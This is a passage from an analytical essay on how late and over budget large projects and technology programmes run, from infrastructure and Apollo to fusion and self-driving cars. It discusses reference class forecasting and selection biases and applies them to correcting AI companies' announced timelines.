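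Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and his colleagues at Oxford have the largest collection of cases. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, draws on more than 16,000 of them. Just under half came in on budget, and about 8.5% came in on budget and on time, as Gardner explains in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023). The collection has since grown to more than 22,000 projects in 126 countries. The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) reports that 50% came in on budget, 8% came in on budget and on time, and 0.5% did both and delivered the promised benefits.

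Dates seem harder to keep than budgets. Out of 100 projects, 50 kept to their budgets, but only 8 of those 50 (16%) also finished on time. Projects that overspent were probably no more punctual, so probably at most about one project in six finished on time. These shares don't show how late the others were, because a week's delay counts the same as ten years'.

Cost overruns vary widely by type of project. In the book's ranking, solar farms, wind farms, power grids, fossil-fuel plants and roads have the mildest overruns, and nuclear projects, Olympic Games, IT, hydroelectric dams and defence have the worst, according to the Lowy Institute's *Why big projects fail*. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) used an earlier, smaller version of the data, in which average overruns ranged from 24% for highways to 85% for dams, according to ENR's *Study*.

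Nuclear power stations cost 120% more than planned on average and took 65% longer, according to a book passage reproduced in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. That delay is an average slippage ratio of 1.65, so a plant scheduled to take six years would take almost ten. Nuclear fission has supplied electricity to grids since the 1950s, so builders were this late with a technology that already worked.

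Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues separately collected data on 401 electricity projects built in 57 countries between 1936 and 2014. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* reports that more than three-quarters went over budget, and that wind and solar again carried much less risk than nuclear plants and large dams. One plausible reason is that a crew installing thousands of identical solar panels gets plenty of practice within weeks, while many crews build only one nuclear plant of a given design.

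### A few projects go enormously wrong

Averages can be misleading because a few disastrous projects account for much of the overspending. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) found that overruns on IT projects follow a power law, which means that each time the size of the overrun doubles, the share of projects that exceed it falls by the same factor. To use invented figures, if 20% of projects overrun by more than 50% and the factor is two, then 10% overrun by more than 100%, 5% by more than 200%, and 2.5% by more than 400%.

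Under the power law, one project in 20 overruns its budget by more than 200%. A planner who assumed a bell curve centred on the budget, with the same 20% of projects overrunning by more than 50%, would expect only about one in 2,600 to do so. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, one such project, NASA's James Webb Space Telescope, went 450% over budget.

Flyvbjerg writes that nuclear plants have extreme delays as well as extreme costs. Multiplying a nuclear builder's schedule by 1.65 gives the average construction time, but a few plants will take far longer, and the typical plant will probably take somewhat less.

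### Critics of the data

A 2002 paper by Flyvbjerg and two co-authors examined the costs of 258 transport projects. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, called its findings myths and accused Flyvbjerg of cherry-picking. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that they had included every project with reliable data, and that their critics had offered no better data.

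Flyvbjerg and his critics disagree about the baseline, the estimate from which an overrun is calculated. Suppose a government approves a bridge at £100 million, signs a contract three years later for £130 million, and ends up paying £143 million. The overrun is 43% measured from the decision to build, but only 10% measured from the contract. Flyvbjerg starts from the decision to build, to find out whether the people who approved the project had accurate figures. His critics prefer the contract, which is a better test of the builders' performance on site. The earlier baseline is better suited to judging a technology builder's public date, because people hear the date and act on it long before the details are settled.

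The sample also doesn't represent all projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the true record is probably worse, because managers with embarrassing results have a reason to withhold them. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because the data are not public. Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain that the organisations supplying the data often insist on confidentiality.

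Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, used figures that anyone can check to study all 138 major road schemes that England's highways agency completed between 2001 and 2016. He had costs for 134 of them. Measuring from the final decision to build, as Flyvbjerg does, he found a median cost overrun of only 2.4%. The mean was 10.4%, because a few schemes overspent badly, one of them by 228%.

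Only 42% of Chapman's road schemes kept to their budgets, a slightly smaller share than in Flyvbjerg's whole collection, although Chapman presents his results as evidence against the gloomy consensus about large projects. His results conflict more clearly with Flyvbjerg's figures for transport, where 86% of projects overspent, by an average of 28%. Some of that gap may arise because Flyvbjerg's transport sample also includes railways, bridges and tunnels. Chapman's study covers costs and benefits, so it doesn't show whether the roads opened on time.

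### Spacecraft and weapons

NASA missions and new weapons involve more research than roads do. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviews both every year.

GAO's *NASA* (2026) covers 18 major projects in development, which together had accumulated 14 years of delay, an average of about nine months each. But three projects accounted for nine and a half of those years: the Orion crew capsule, an experimental supersonic aircraft and a radar satellite that NASA built with India. The other fifteen averaged less than four months. Overspending is similarly uneven. GAO's *NASA* (2025) found that three of the 53 projects completed since 2009 caused almost half of the total.

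The average delay was about 13 months in 2019, the longest since the annual reviews began, according to GAO (2019). The fall to nine months doesn't prove that NASA has become more punctual, because late projects leave the average once they launch and new ones enter with no delay. All three of the very late projects have now launched, so next year's average should fall again even if nothing else changes.

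NASA also doesn't count early delays. It sets a project's official schedule only near the end of preliminary design, by which time the team is supposed to have finished developing the technology. If a mission then has five years to go and arrives nine months late, its slippage ratio is only 1.15.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports total development times for major weapons programmes. These include the time originally planned, so they don't measure delay. The 43 programmes that had delivered a first usable capability took an average of 132 months, or 11 years, from start to delivery. Another 17 that had not yet delivered were expected to take 149 months.

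The expected average of 149 months is probably too low. Six programmes had abandoned their old delivery dates without setting new ones, so the average leaves them out. Eight others had postponed tests or production decisions over the past year but kept their delivery dates, as Commonwealth Fusion Systems did with its power plant. GAO also lists three programmes that the Pentagon had ended, had cut back or was considering cancelling after five to 13 years of development.

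### Promises on Kickstarter

A start-up founder's announcement is more like a Kickstarter campaign than a government department's schedule for a warship. On Kickstarter, a website for funding products that don't exist yet, founders describe the product, promise a delivery date and collect buyers' money in advance.

In *Dynamics of Crowdfunding*, Mollick (2014) examined 471 design and technology projects that had raised their money and promised delivery before July 2012, and could establish what had happened to 381 of them. 24.9% delivered on time, and 33% had still not delivered when he checked. The products that had arrived were 1.3 months late on average, which understates the eventual delay because the slowest projects were still unfinished.

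A project that raised ten times its goal was half as likely to deliver at a given time as one that raised just enough. Mollick cites CNNMoney interviews with the founders of the 50 best-funded projects of 2012, who blamed delays on manufacturing, shipping, certification and the sudden change of scale. The interviews produced no evidence that founders had deliberately promised dates they couldn't meet. Outright fraud also looked rare, since only 14 of the 381 projects had issued refunds or stopped answering backers.

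Mollick later surveyed 47,188 backers for *Delivery Rates on Kickstarter* and estimated that about 9% of funded projects never deliver. So most of these founders made what they had promised, though usually late. Like AI executives, they give public dates to people whose money they want, but a typical Kickstarter product is much smaller and needs no scientific discovery.

### Reference class forecasting

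Flyvbjerg turned records like these into a three-step procedure called reference class forecasting, which puts Kahneman and Tversky's outside view into practice.

1. Choose a class of finished projects that resemble the new one.
2. Calculate the percentage by which each project overran and put the results in order. For any percentage *x*, this gives F(*x*), the share of projects that overran by *x* or less.
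3. Decide what chance of an overrun, *r*, is acceptable, and find the smallest *x* for which F(*x*) is at least 1 − *r*. That *x* is the uplift, the percentage to add to the planners' own estimate.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) reports cost overruns for 172 roads. Of these, 40% overran by no more than 10%, and 80% by no more than 32%. Suppose planners estimate that a new road will cost £100 million. If the government will accept a 20% chance of overspending, it should budget £132 million. A budget of £110 million would leave a 60% chance of overspending.

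Railways need larger uplifts. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) gives a median overrun of 40% for rail projects and an 80th percentile of 57%. A railway with the same £100 million estimate therefore needs a budget of £140 million to have an even chance of staying within it, and £157 million for an 80% chance.

The procedure also works for dates, using delays instead of extra costs, but an uplift can't help a project that never finishes. About 40% of the curriculum teams that Seymour Fox remembered never finished, so such a team would have had at least about a 40% chance of missing its date, whatever uplift it used.

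The UK's transport department and Treasury adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. According to the *Peer review of optimism bias research report*, the department's uplifts now cover delays and missing benefits as well as costs, and they vary with a project's stage in the approval process. Planners can therefore use the figures for the stage they have reached, which partly answers the argument about baselines.

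Chapman's data on roads offer a rough test of whether budgets improved. Among schemes completed between 2001 and 2008, the median overrun was 11% and 33% kept to their budgets. Among those completed between 2009 and 2016, the median scheme came in 6% under budget and 61% kept to theirs. The timing is consistent with uplifts having helped, but Chapman credits several reforms, including better procurement and programme management, and the later group contains only 41 schemes. Uplifts can also improve these figures without making any road cheaper, because a bigger budget is easier to keep. That still counts as success for a forecaster, whose aim is an accurate estimate.

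Estimates based on past projects aren't always accurate. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* examines the Signalling Programme, a Danish railway project for which such an estimate proved wrong. One miss is weak evidence against a method that gives only odds, but it shows how much the method depends on finding suitable past projects for comparison. Park (2021) also points out in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* that the method was originally meant to correct honest mistakes, whereas public officials may also have political reasons to prefer a low estimate.

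### Where known methods run out

Almost all these projects had won approval or funding before anyone started measuring, and most of the samples consist largely of finished projects. Governments seldom approve a bridge before engineers know how to build it. The base rates therefore mainly measure delays in carrying out a plan, such as late parts, design changes and slow contractors. They would be a reasonable guide to when an AI company will finish a new data centre, but they are little help in predicting whether researchers will solve an open problem in five years, in fifty, or at all. The National Ignition Facility's long delay in achieving ignition, for example, came after its lasers were finished.

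The Pentagon has had similar trouble with technology that wasn't ready. It runs a fast track for programmes that should finish within five years, but 18 of the 40 that joined between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies. GAO found that nine programmes that started with several such technologies made only limited progress in developing them. GAO recommends that programmes either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, so they can't delay the rest of the programme.

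Alexander Budzier, who works with Flyvbjerg's data, would be suspicious of any builder who used this to dismiss the record. He told the Project Management Institute that the biggest warning sign of a large cost overrun is people on a project saying that it is unique. They may overspend because they ignore useful precedents, or because the work really is new and so harder to plan. Anyone who hears this claim should expect trouble in either case, but if the work really is new, delays on past roads and power stations can't be used to estimate how much time to add.

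## Builders who met or beat their dates

A few programmes attempted things nobody had done before and still met the dates their leaders had announced. They shared advantages that some late builders also had. These programmes are famous because they succeeded, so they can't show how often builders meet their dates.

| Programme | Forecast | Result | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | May 1961: a man on the Moon and safely back by the end of 1969 | July 1969 | 0.95 |
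| Polaris missile | Around New Year 1958: first armed submarine ready in October 1960 | First patrol on 15 November 1960 | 1.0 |
| Human Genome Project | 1990: complete sequence by the end of 2005 | April 2003, with gaps | 0.8 |
| SunShot | 2011: power from large solar plants at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour by 2020 | September 2017 | 0.7 |
| Operation Warp Speed | May 2020: first vaccine doses by January 2021 | December 2020 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
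| Moore's law | 1965: components per chip double every year until 1975 | Roughly correct | About 1 |
| Falcon Heavy | April 2011: first launch in late 2012 or early 2013 | February 2018 | 3.4 to 3.9 |

### Apollo's two spare years

In February 1961 a NASA study group concluded that astronauts could land on the Moon between 1968 and 1971 without any new inventions or breakthroughs. *Project Apollo* (Seamans, 2005) describes how politicians then pushed for an earlier date. Two days after the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit, a congressman asked Seamans, then NASA's general manager, whether the agency could match a reported Soviet goal of 1967. Seamans said NASA was aiming for 1969 or 1970, but conceded that 1967 "may very well be achievable".

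A draft of President Kennedy's speech to Congress that May promised a landing in 1967. James Webb, the head of NASA, asked the White House to change it, and Kennedy said "before this decade is out" instead. That gave NASA two more years to deal with any problems, according to American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position*.

NASA kept late 1967 as its working target. Webb wrote to Kennedy in October 1962 that the chance of meeting target dates set that far ahead was "no better than fifty-fifty", but that the odds of a landing within the decade were "excellent" (NASA 1962). He said NASA chose a difficult date to keep everyone working hard, and that nobody should treat it as a forecast.

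Then, in January 1967, a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, and NASA did not fly a crew again until October 1968. Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon on 20 July 1969, about five months before Kennedy's deadline and more than 18 months after NASA's own working target. The slippage ratio for that target, counted from the date of Webb's letter, is 1.3. People would now cite Apollo as a late programme if Kennedy had read out the draft.

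Webb was just as cautious about money. The study group had left out several large items and estimated $7 billion. Webb told Kennedy that a landing would cost more than $20 billion, according to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*. The historian Johnson writes that reaching the first landing cost more than $19 billion.

### Polaris and its easier milestone

Polaris was a nuclear missile that a submarine could fire from underwater at a target over a thousand miles away. Rear Admiral William Raborn, who ran the programme, first aimed for 1963, according to Time. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the US defence secretary, Neil McElroy, brought the date forward to October 1960, according to *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*. The USS George Washington left on the first armed patrol in mid-November 1960.

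Polaris was two to three years ahead of the 1963 date for its first missiles. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed the warhead, says the first patrol came five years ahead of the original schedule (*The Polaris program*), but it is comparing the patrol with the 1965 date for full capability.

The Navy saved some of that time by settling for a converted attack submarine and a shorter-range missile. Shipbuilders cut the submarine's hull in half and inserted a missile compartment, according to the Defense Department, instead of waiting for a submarine designed to carry missiles. The first missiles had a range of 1,200 nautical miles, and Nuclear Companion describes them as an interim weapon that fell short of the programme's 1,500-mile objective.

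McElroy's letter also gave dates for the air force's two intercontinental missiles, June 1959 for Atlas and July 1961 for Titan. The air force declared the first Atlas missiles operational in September 1959 and the first Titan squadron in April 1962, for ratios of about 1.1 and 1.2. These two missiles are better evidence than Polaris of how reliable the Pentagon's missile dates were in that period, because they weren't chosen for being on time.

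Raborn's office became famous for its computerised scheduling system, PERT, and many managers copied it. *The Polaris System Development* (Sapolsky, 1972) examines how the programme's supporters protected it from rivals within the government. Laufer (2014) quotes Sapolsky's conclusion that it "mattered not whether the parts of the system functioned or even existed". People's belief in the system mattered because it won the office money and priority and kept the auditors away.

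### The genome, nearly complete

*Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (NIH and Department of Energy, 1990) set out a plan to sequence all human DNA, about 3 billion letters, in roughly 15 years. The planners knew existing technology could not do this. When experts reviewed the idea two years earlier, the longest continuous stretch of human DNA anyone had sequenced was 67,000 letters. The planners therefore left most of the sequencing until later and spent the first years mapping the genome and developing cheaper ways to sequence it.

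This worked so well that in 1998 the project's leaders brought the finish date forward to the end of 2003 (*New goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, *Science*). They finished in April 2003 and spent $2.7 billion instead of the expected $3 billion, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003).

By then the goal had narrowed to 95% of the part of the genome that contains genes, and the project reached 99%. Nearly 400 gaps remained in that part, and the project had left out other long, repetitive stretches. In 2022 another group filled in the last 8% of the genome, apart from the Y chromosome, and published the result as *The complete sequence of a human genome*. The slippage ratio is about 2 for anyone who took "complete" literally in 1990, but most biologists wanted the genes, which they got early.

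### Cheap solar power and fast vaccines

The US Department of Energy started SunShot in 2011 to make solar power competitive without subsidies by 2020. Large solar plants reached the target of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017, down from about 28 cents (Department of Energy's *New Solar Opportunities for a New Decade*). The department later set separate targets of about 9 cents for homes and 7 cents for businesses, according to Power Magazine's *U.S. Utility-Scale PV Meets Subsidy-Free Price Target Three Years Early*. In 2017 solar power still cost 16 cents for homes and 11 cents for businesses.

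How much credit the department deserves is unclear. It funded research but didn't make the panels, and it attributed the result largely to falling hardware costs (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Achievement of SunShot Goal* (2017)). Wesoff (2017), in *SunShot $1 per Watt Solar Cost Goal*, asks how crucial the department was. SunShot's date was more like an accurate forecast for a whole industry than a builder's promise about its own work.

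Operation Warp Speed, the US government's COVID-19 vaccine programme, backed six vaccine candidates with more than $10 billion. Companies began manufacturing before their trials ended, so that doses would be ready as soon as regulators approved them (GAO's *Operation Warp Speed*). The US regulator authorised two vaccines in December 2020, seven months after the programme began.

Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December, but only about 3 million got a first dose. By 31 January companies had released 63.7 million doses, which Craven (2021), in *GAO*, reports as a failure to produce 300 million by that month. The official goal was less clear, because the Department of Health and Human Services' *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* promised 300 million doses "with the initial doses available by January 2021". This gives a date only for the first doses, and on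 that reading the programme met its one firm date.

### A forecast that became a schedule

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten years, and it roughly did. In 1975 he revised the doubling period to two years, and this version became known as Moore's law.

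Intel's first processor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling that number every two years would give about 77 billion by 2021, after 25 doublings. Apple's largest laptop chip that year had 57 billion, which put the industry less than a year behind that pace.

Moore's law lasted partly because companies planned around it. From the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps listing what future chips would require and when. A company making lenses or chemicals knew what year its customers would need better ones, and that they would buy from a rival if it was late. Because everyone prepared for the same date, it was easier to meet. This didn't work forever. Intel planned a new generation of chips for about 2016 but didn't ship them in volume until 2019.

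### Falcon Heavy: late, but it flew

On 5 April 2011 Elon Musk announced Falcon Heavy, a rocket made from three of SpaceX's Falcon 9 boosters side by side. It was due at its Californian launch site by the end of 2012, "with liftoff to follow soon thereafter" (SpaceNews' *Falcon Heavy will lift more than twice as much as any other*). Universe Today's *SpaceX Unveils Launch of Falcon Heavy, Worlds Most Powerful Rocket by 2013* reported that he expected to launch it in late 2012 or early 2013. The rocket first flew on 6 February 2018, from Florida.

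SpaceX also changed the design. GPS Daily's *SpaceX Antes Up With Falcon Heavy* (2011) describes the announced version, which would have pumped fuel from the side boosters into the middle one during flight. SpaceX dropped the fuel pumping, but it had improved the Falcon 9 so much in the meantime that Falcon Heavy could lift about 64 tonnes instead of the promised 53.

Whether a five-year delay is worse than outright failure depends on what else the customer can do. Suppose a satellite would earn its owner $10 million a month. If the owner waits for a rocket that is five years late, they lose $600 million in revenue. If the builder gives up early and the owner finds another rocket that flies one year after the original date, they lose $120 million. The satellite company ViaSat had booked a Falcon Heavy, but in 2016 moved its satellite to a European rocket, which launched it the following year.

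For a customer with no alternative, failure is much worse than delay. If a customer needs the technology only later, the delay may not matter at all. NASA launched its Europa Clipper probe towards Jupiter on a Falcon Heavy in 2024, and the fact that the rocket had missed its 2013 date no longer made any difference. Customers in ViaSat's position suffer most when a builder keeps announcing short delays, because each one makes it seem worth waiting a little longer.

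### What the punctual programmes shared

The successes have several features in common, but each feature also appears in a failure or a badly delayed project.

| Feature | A failure or long delay with it | A success without it |
|---|---|---|
| The principle already worked | The Soviet Moon rocket, which failed on all four launches | Polaris, in part: its warhead was well beyond what anyone had built |
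| Several approaches at once | HIV vaccines | Apollo, which settled on one main rocket in 1962 |
| More money when trouble came | ITER | The genome project |
| A milestone fixed in advance | The National Ignition Facility's 2012 deadline | The genome project, which narrowed its goal |
| An emergency or a race | HIV vaccines | SunShot |

The genome project finished early even though its early funding fell short of the plan, which casts doubt on the common claim that money made the difference. Its planners had assumed $200 million a year, but funding stayed below that level in the early years and was about $170 million in 1994, according to the Department of Energy. ITER has received far more money than planned, yet its start date has slipped by 18 years.

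Trying several approaches helps most when they don't all depend on the same unknown. If six vaccine candidates each have a 40% chance of working and fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6^6, or about 95%. If all six face the same obstacle and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 40%. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Researchers have since tried many candidates, but forty years later none had reached the market.

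Most people recover from COVID-19, which showed that the immune system can defeat that virus, whereas almost nobody clears HIV without treatment. This suggests that a proven principle matters more than the other features, though it mainly affects whether a technology arrives at all, rather than when. Nuclear power stations, for example, are usually finished late even though the principle is proven.

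Even this rule depends on how broadly one defines the principle. Biologists in 1990 and Google's car engineers in 2015 both had a method that worked on a small scale. The biologists could read DNA, but not 3 billion letters of it at a reasonable price. Google's car could drive a blind man through Austin, but could not handle every street in every city. The biologists could measure the remaining work because they knew how many letters were left and what each one cost, while the engineers couldn't count the rare situations they had yet to meet.

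### Who set the dates

Governments set four of the six dates that builders met or nearly met: those for Apollo, Polaris, SunShot and Warp Speed. The people doing the work set the other two, for the genome project and Moore's law. Apollo could fit in either group, because Kennedy announced the date but the head of NASA had chosen it.

None of the six dates came from a chief executive announcing a company's own product. Executives do sometimes keep such dates, as Tesla did with its Shanghai factory and OpenAI did with its goal of an AI research intern. But Apollo and Warp Speed are weak evidence for trusting a company's date, because the governments that announced those dates also paid for much of the work. Webb also had an unusual reason to prefer a later date, because he already had the president's support and a missed deadline would have embarrassed the country in front of the Soviet Union.

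## How the choice of cases changes the answer

Someone who judged builders by the records of Apollo and the genome project would take the next date they heard almost at face value, but if they used the record of Tesla's robotaxis instead, they would multiply the predicted wait by at least four and a half.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose 70% of 60-year-old women live to 80, but the figure is 50% for those who smoke and 90% for those who run marathons. If a woman does both, her chance seems to depend on which group an insurer puts her in. The insurer could look only at women who do both, but it may insure just three of them, too few for a reliable estimate.

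Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem also affects informative accounts of probability that don't define it as a frequency, although people often assume otherwise. He thinks part of the puzzle goes away once people accept that a probability is always relative to some condition. On this view, the woman has one chance given that she smokes and another given that she runs, and no further fact makes one of them her real chance. But he concedes that she still doesn't know which number to act on.

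OpenAI's plan to build an automated AI researcher raises the same problem. It is a software project, a research programme and an announcement by a company that needs investors' money. The closest comparison would be OpenAI's earlier forecasts of the same kind, but few of their target dates have passed.

### Forecasts people remember and forecasts that vanish

Even when people agree on which forecasts to count, they hear about only some of them. They quote failed forecasts more often than accurate or cautious ones, which makes builders look more overoptimistic than they are. Herbert Simon's prediction that a computer would be chess champion by 1967 is much better known than Donald Michie's 1972 survey of computer scientists, in which the median estimate for human-level AI was fifty years.

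Early dates are also more likely to be published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has an urgent reason to write about it, and publishers prefer alarming books. Suppose also that ten people write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others will probably leave it out. A reader who collects predictions from the ten books will find only the early ones.

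People who collect predictions can add to the skew toward early dates. The futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a person in conversation, before 2030. The collection of AI predictions that Armstrong and Sotala used counted Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's. AI Impacts estimates that these effects together make the dates in public statements less than a decade earlier than those in survey answers.

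People tend to forget the forecasts of companies that close, which makes builders look more punctual than they are. Suppose twenty start-ups each promise a product within four years. Five deliver after six years and fifteen go bankrupt. Ten years on, a customer finds five companies, each with a slippage ratio of 1.5, and may never learn that three-quarters of the promises failed completely. Ford's partner Argo AI was large enough for people to remember its closure, but most start-ups aren't. A surviving company can also remove a forecast from its website, as Helion did with its 2028 prediction.

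The choice of cases matters with older technologies too. In 1863, enthusiasts in Paris founded a society to promote heavier-than-air flying machines, forty years before the Wright brothers flew. Someone who compares an AI company with the Wrights has picked builders who became famous because they succeeded.

### Who becomes a builder

Some selection happens before anyone makes a forecast. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, asked why the heads of AI companies expected AGI so much sooner than most academics did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at the University of Cambridge, suggested that career choices might explain the difference, because people who are very optimistic about present techniques are "probably more likely to go and work at one of the companies".

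*Group Differences in AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, points out that if optimists are more likely to join a field, the field's dates would be too early even if everyone's errors were random. Suppose a technology is ten years away, and people's guesses follow a bell curve centred on ten years with a standard deviation of four, so about two-thirds of them fall between six and fourteen. If only those who guess less than ten years join the companies, their average guess is 10 − 0.8 × 4, or 6.8 years, even though nobody has exaggerated and the public's average guess is correct.

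Forgotten companies and famous misses distort the record of how late builders have been. The dates themselves are also too early, because the people who join a field are optimistic about it. A listener should allow for this optimism even with a perfect record of past forecasts.

Nobody knows how large the effect is in AI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gap of about two decades between AGI researchers' dates and those of other AI researchers as a rough upper limit on the bias. The AGI researchers may have known more. People who stayed out of the field may also have been too pessimistic, but AI Impacts attributes most of the gap to the AGI researchers because they were a small, unusual group. That was reasonable for the forecasts it had, which are now more than a decade old. AI companies have since hired so many researchers that the remaining academics may be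 an unusual group too.

### One man, seven misses

A builder who makes many forecasts can account for much of a list. Musk made seven of the thirteen self-driving forecasts listed earlier whose dates have passed. Three of the other six came from Google's project or from Waymo, its successor. The thirteen forecasts therefore come from five companies, and the "next year" forecast that Ehsan reported this December will not increase the number of companies when it comes due.

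Statisticians can estimate how much repeated evidence is worth. If the errors of *n* forecasts have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the forecasts are as informative about the average error as this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Nobody has measured the correlation between Musk's errors, but 0.8 is plausible for one man forecasting one product. His seven forecasts would then count as about 1.2 independent forecasts (7 ÷ 5.8).

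Counting repeated forecasts separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is, but it doesn't always make the builder look later. The invented builder who said "within a year" five Januaries in a row had a ratio of 5 for his first forecast. His average over all five is 3, because he made each repeat closer to the day he delivered.

### The earliest voice

Suppose now that ten builders forecast the same milestone, which is again ten years away. Their guesses are independent and follow the same bell curve, so none of the ten is biased. A newspaper prints the earliest. The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the centre, so the expected date in the newspaper is

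10 − 1.54 × 4 ≈ 3.8 years away.

When the technology arrives after ten years, readers will work out a slippage ratio of about 2.6 and conclude that builders are hopeless optimists.

The effect grows with the number of builders. The earliest guess averages 7.7 years with two builders, 5.3 years with five, and one year with fifty. A field can therefore seem to become more optimistic just because more companies have joined it. More than 25 companies have joined the fusion field in the past five years.

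Real builders read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their guesses aren't independent. If the guesses have a correlation of 0.5, the earliest of ten is about 5.6 years on average, instead of 3.8. But the builders then also share part of their error, which averaging all ten guesses won't remove.

How much to correct a date depends on how it reached the listener. If a reporter chose it as the earliest of ten, multiplying the predicted wait by 2.6 is about right. If the listener picked one builder to follow before hearing any dates, the same correction would turn an unbiased forecast of ten years into 26. For the same reason, a ratio measured on famous quotations is not a suitable correction for the median answer in a survey.

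A reader can also pick out the earliest date in one person's forecast. Barfield quotes Dario Amodei as saying AGI "could come as early as 2026". That is the early end of a range, but people who remember only the year will treat it as his best guess.

### Scoring a date that has not come true

Anyone who averages slippage ratios has to decide how to treat unresolved predictions. Dropping them leaves out the slowest projects, and scoring even one as infinitely late makes the average infinite. Using the minimum ratio for each is more informative than either, but that ratio depends on how one interprets the forecast.

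At an investor event on 22 April 2019, Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in "a year, maybe a year in three months, but next year for sure", according to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. The last phrase gave him until the end of 2020, or 1.7 years. By early December 2026, 7.6 years had passed and Tesla was still far short of a million, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is at least 4.5.

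Holding Musk strictly to "a year" makes the ratio at least 7.6. A more lenient test would count any Tesla taxi that carried customers with no supervisor on board. Those rides began on 22 January 2026, when Tesla's head of AI said "a few" of its cars would run that way (Claims Journal, 2026). By that test, the prediction has come true, with a ratio of 4.0.

ITER's ratio depends even more on the end date used. In 2006 the partners allowed about ten years for first plasma. Twenty years have passed without it, so the ratio is at least 2. The higher figure of 2.8 assumes the current plan, in which research starts in 2034, 28 years after the agreement, but the project has missed or moved every earlier forecast.

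The 2034 start, with 150 times the current, is also a harder milestone than the brief test planned for 2025, and ITER says the two schedules aren't directly comparable, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*. The experiments with deuterium and tritium are easier to compare. They slipped only from 2035 to 2039, which gives a ratio of 1.2 counted from 2016. So a critic can quote a ratio of 2.8 for ITER and a supporter can quote 1.2, and both are calculated correctly.

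Medical researchers have long dealt with unfinished cases, because trials usually end while some patients are still alive. They use survival analysis, which counts such a patient as having lived at least until the trial ended. The same method works for late technologies. In an invented example, four of six forecasts came true, at ratios of 1, 1.5, 3 and 4. The other two are unresolved, with minimum ratios of 2 and 4.5. The analyst works upwards through the ratios and, at each one, considers only the forecasts still under observation.

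1. At a ratio of 1, one of the six comes true, leaving 83% outstanding.
2. At 1.5, one of the remaining five comes true, leaving 67%.
3. At 2, the first unresolved forecast drops out of view. The analyst removes it without counting it as a success or a failure.
4. At 3, one of the remaining three comes true. Two-thirds of 67% leaves 44%.
5. At 4, one of the remaining two comes true, leaving 22%.

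The median ratio for such forecasts is 3, because more than half have come true by that ratio. Dropping the two unresolved forecasts would lower the median to 2.25, and assuming that they would never come true would raise it to 3.5.

The method assumes that a forecast that is no longer tracked has the same prospects as others that had been pending as long. That may be fair for ITER, which is still under construction. It is wrong for Lockheed Martin's truck-sized reactor, because the company gave up, so the analyst should record that forecast as abandoned.

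Survival analysis also can't make up for a short record. A 1972 forecast that allowed fifty years can have a ratio of at most about 1.1 by now, however late the technology eventually arrives. The very high ratios so far come mostly from people who, like Musk, promised something within a year or two.

### One AI date, four answers

In October 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's goal was to have "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports. Counting to the end of that month, he allowed 29 months. A listener can correct this by multiplying the 29 months by the slippage ratio of an earlier project, or by adding as many years as that project was late:

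| Earlier project | Slippage ratio | Date after multiplying | Date after adding the delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that finished on time | 1 | March 2028 | March 2028 |
| SPARC, if it starts up at the end of 2027 | 1.5 | Mid-2029 | 2030 |
| ITER, on its current plan | 2.8 | 2032 | 2046 |
| Musk's million robotaxis | At least 4.5 | 2036 or later | 2034 or later |

The corrected dates, all based on the same sentence of Altman's, run from 2028 to 2036 in one column and from 2028 to 2046 in the other. ITER and the robotaxis switch order between the columns because ITER's delay is much longer in years, but Musk's is longer relative to the time he had allowed. Multiplying makes sense if delays grow with the length of the plan, and adding makes sense otherwise.

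The choice of class matters more here than a fairly large change in Altman's date. If he had said March 2029, a listener using a ratio of 1.5 would have expected the researcher in late 2030, about 18 months later than before. Switching the ratio from 1.5 to 4.5 pushes the expected date back by more than seven years.

Averaging the ratios still requires deciding which cases to include. The four ratios in the table average 2.45, which gives the autumn of 2031. Leaving out Musk lowers the average to 1.8 and moves the date to early 2030.

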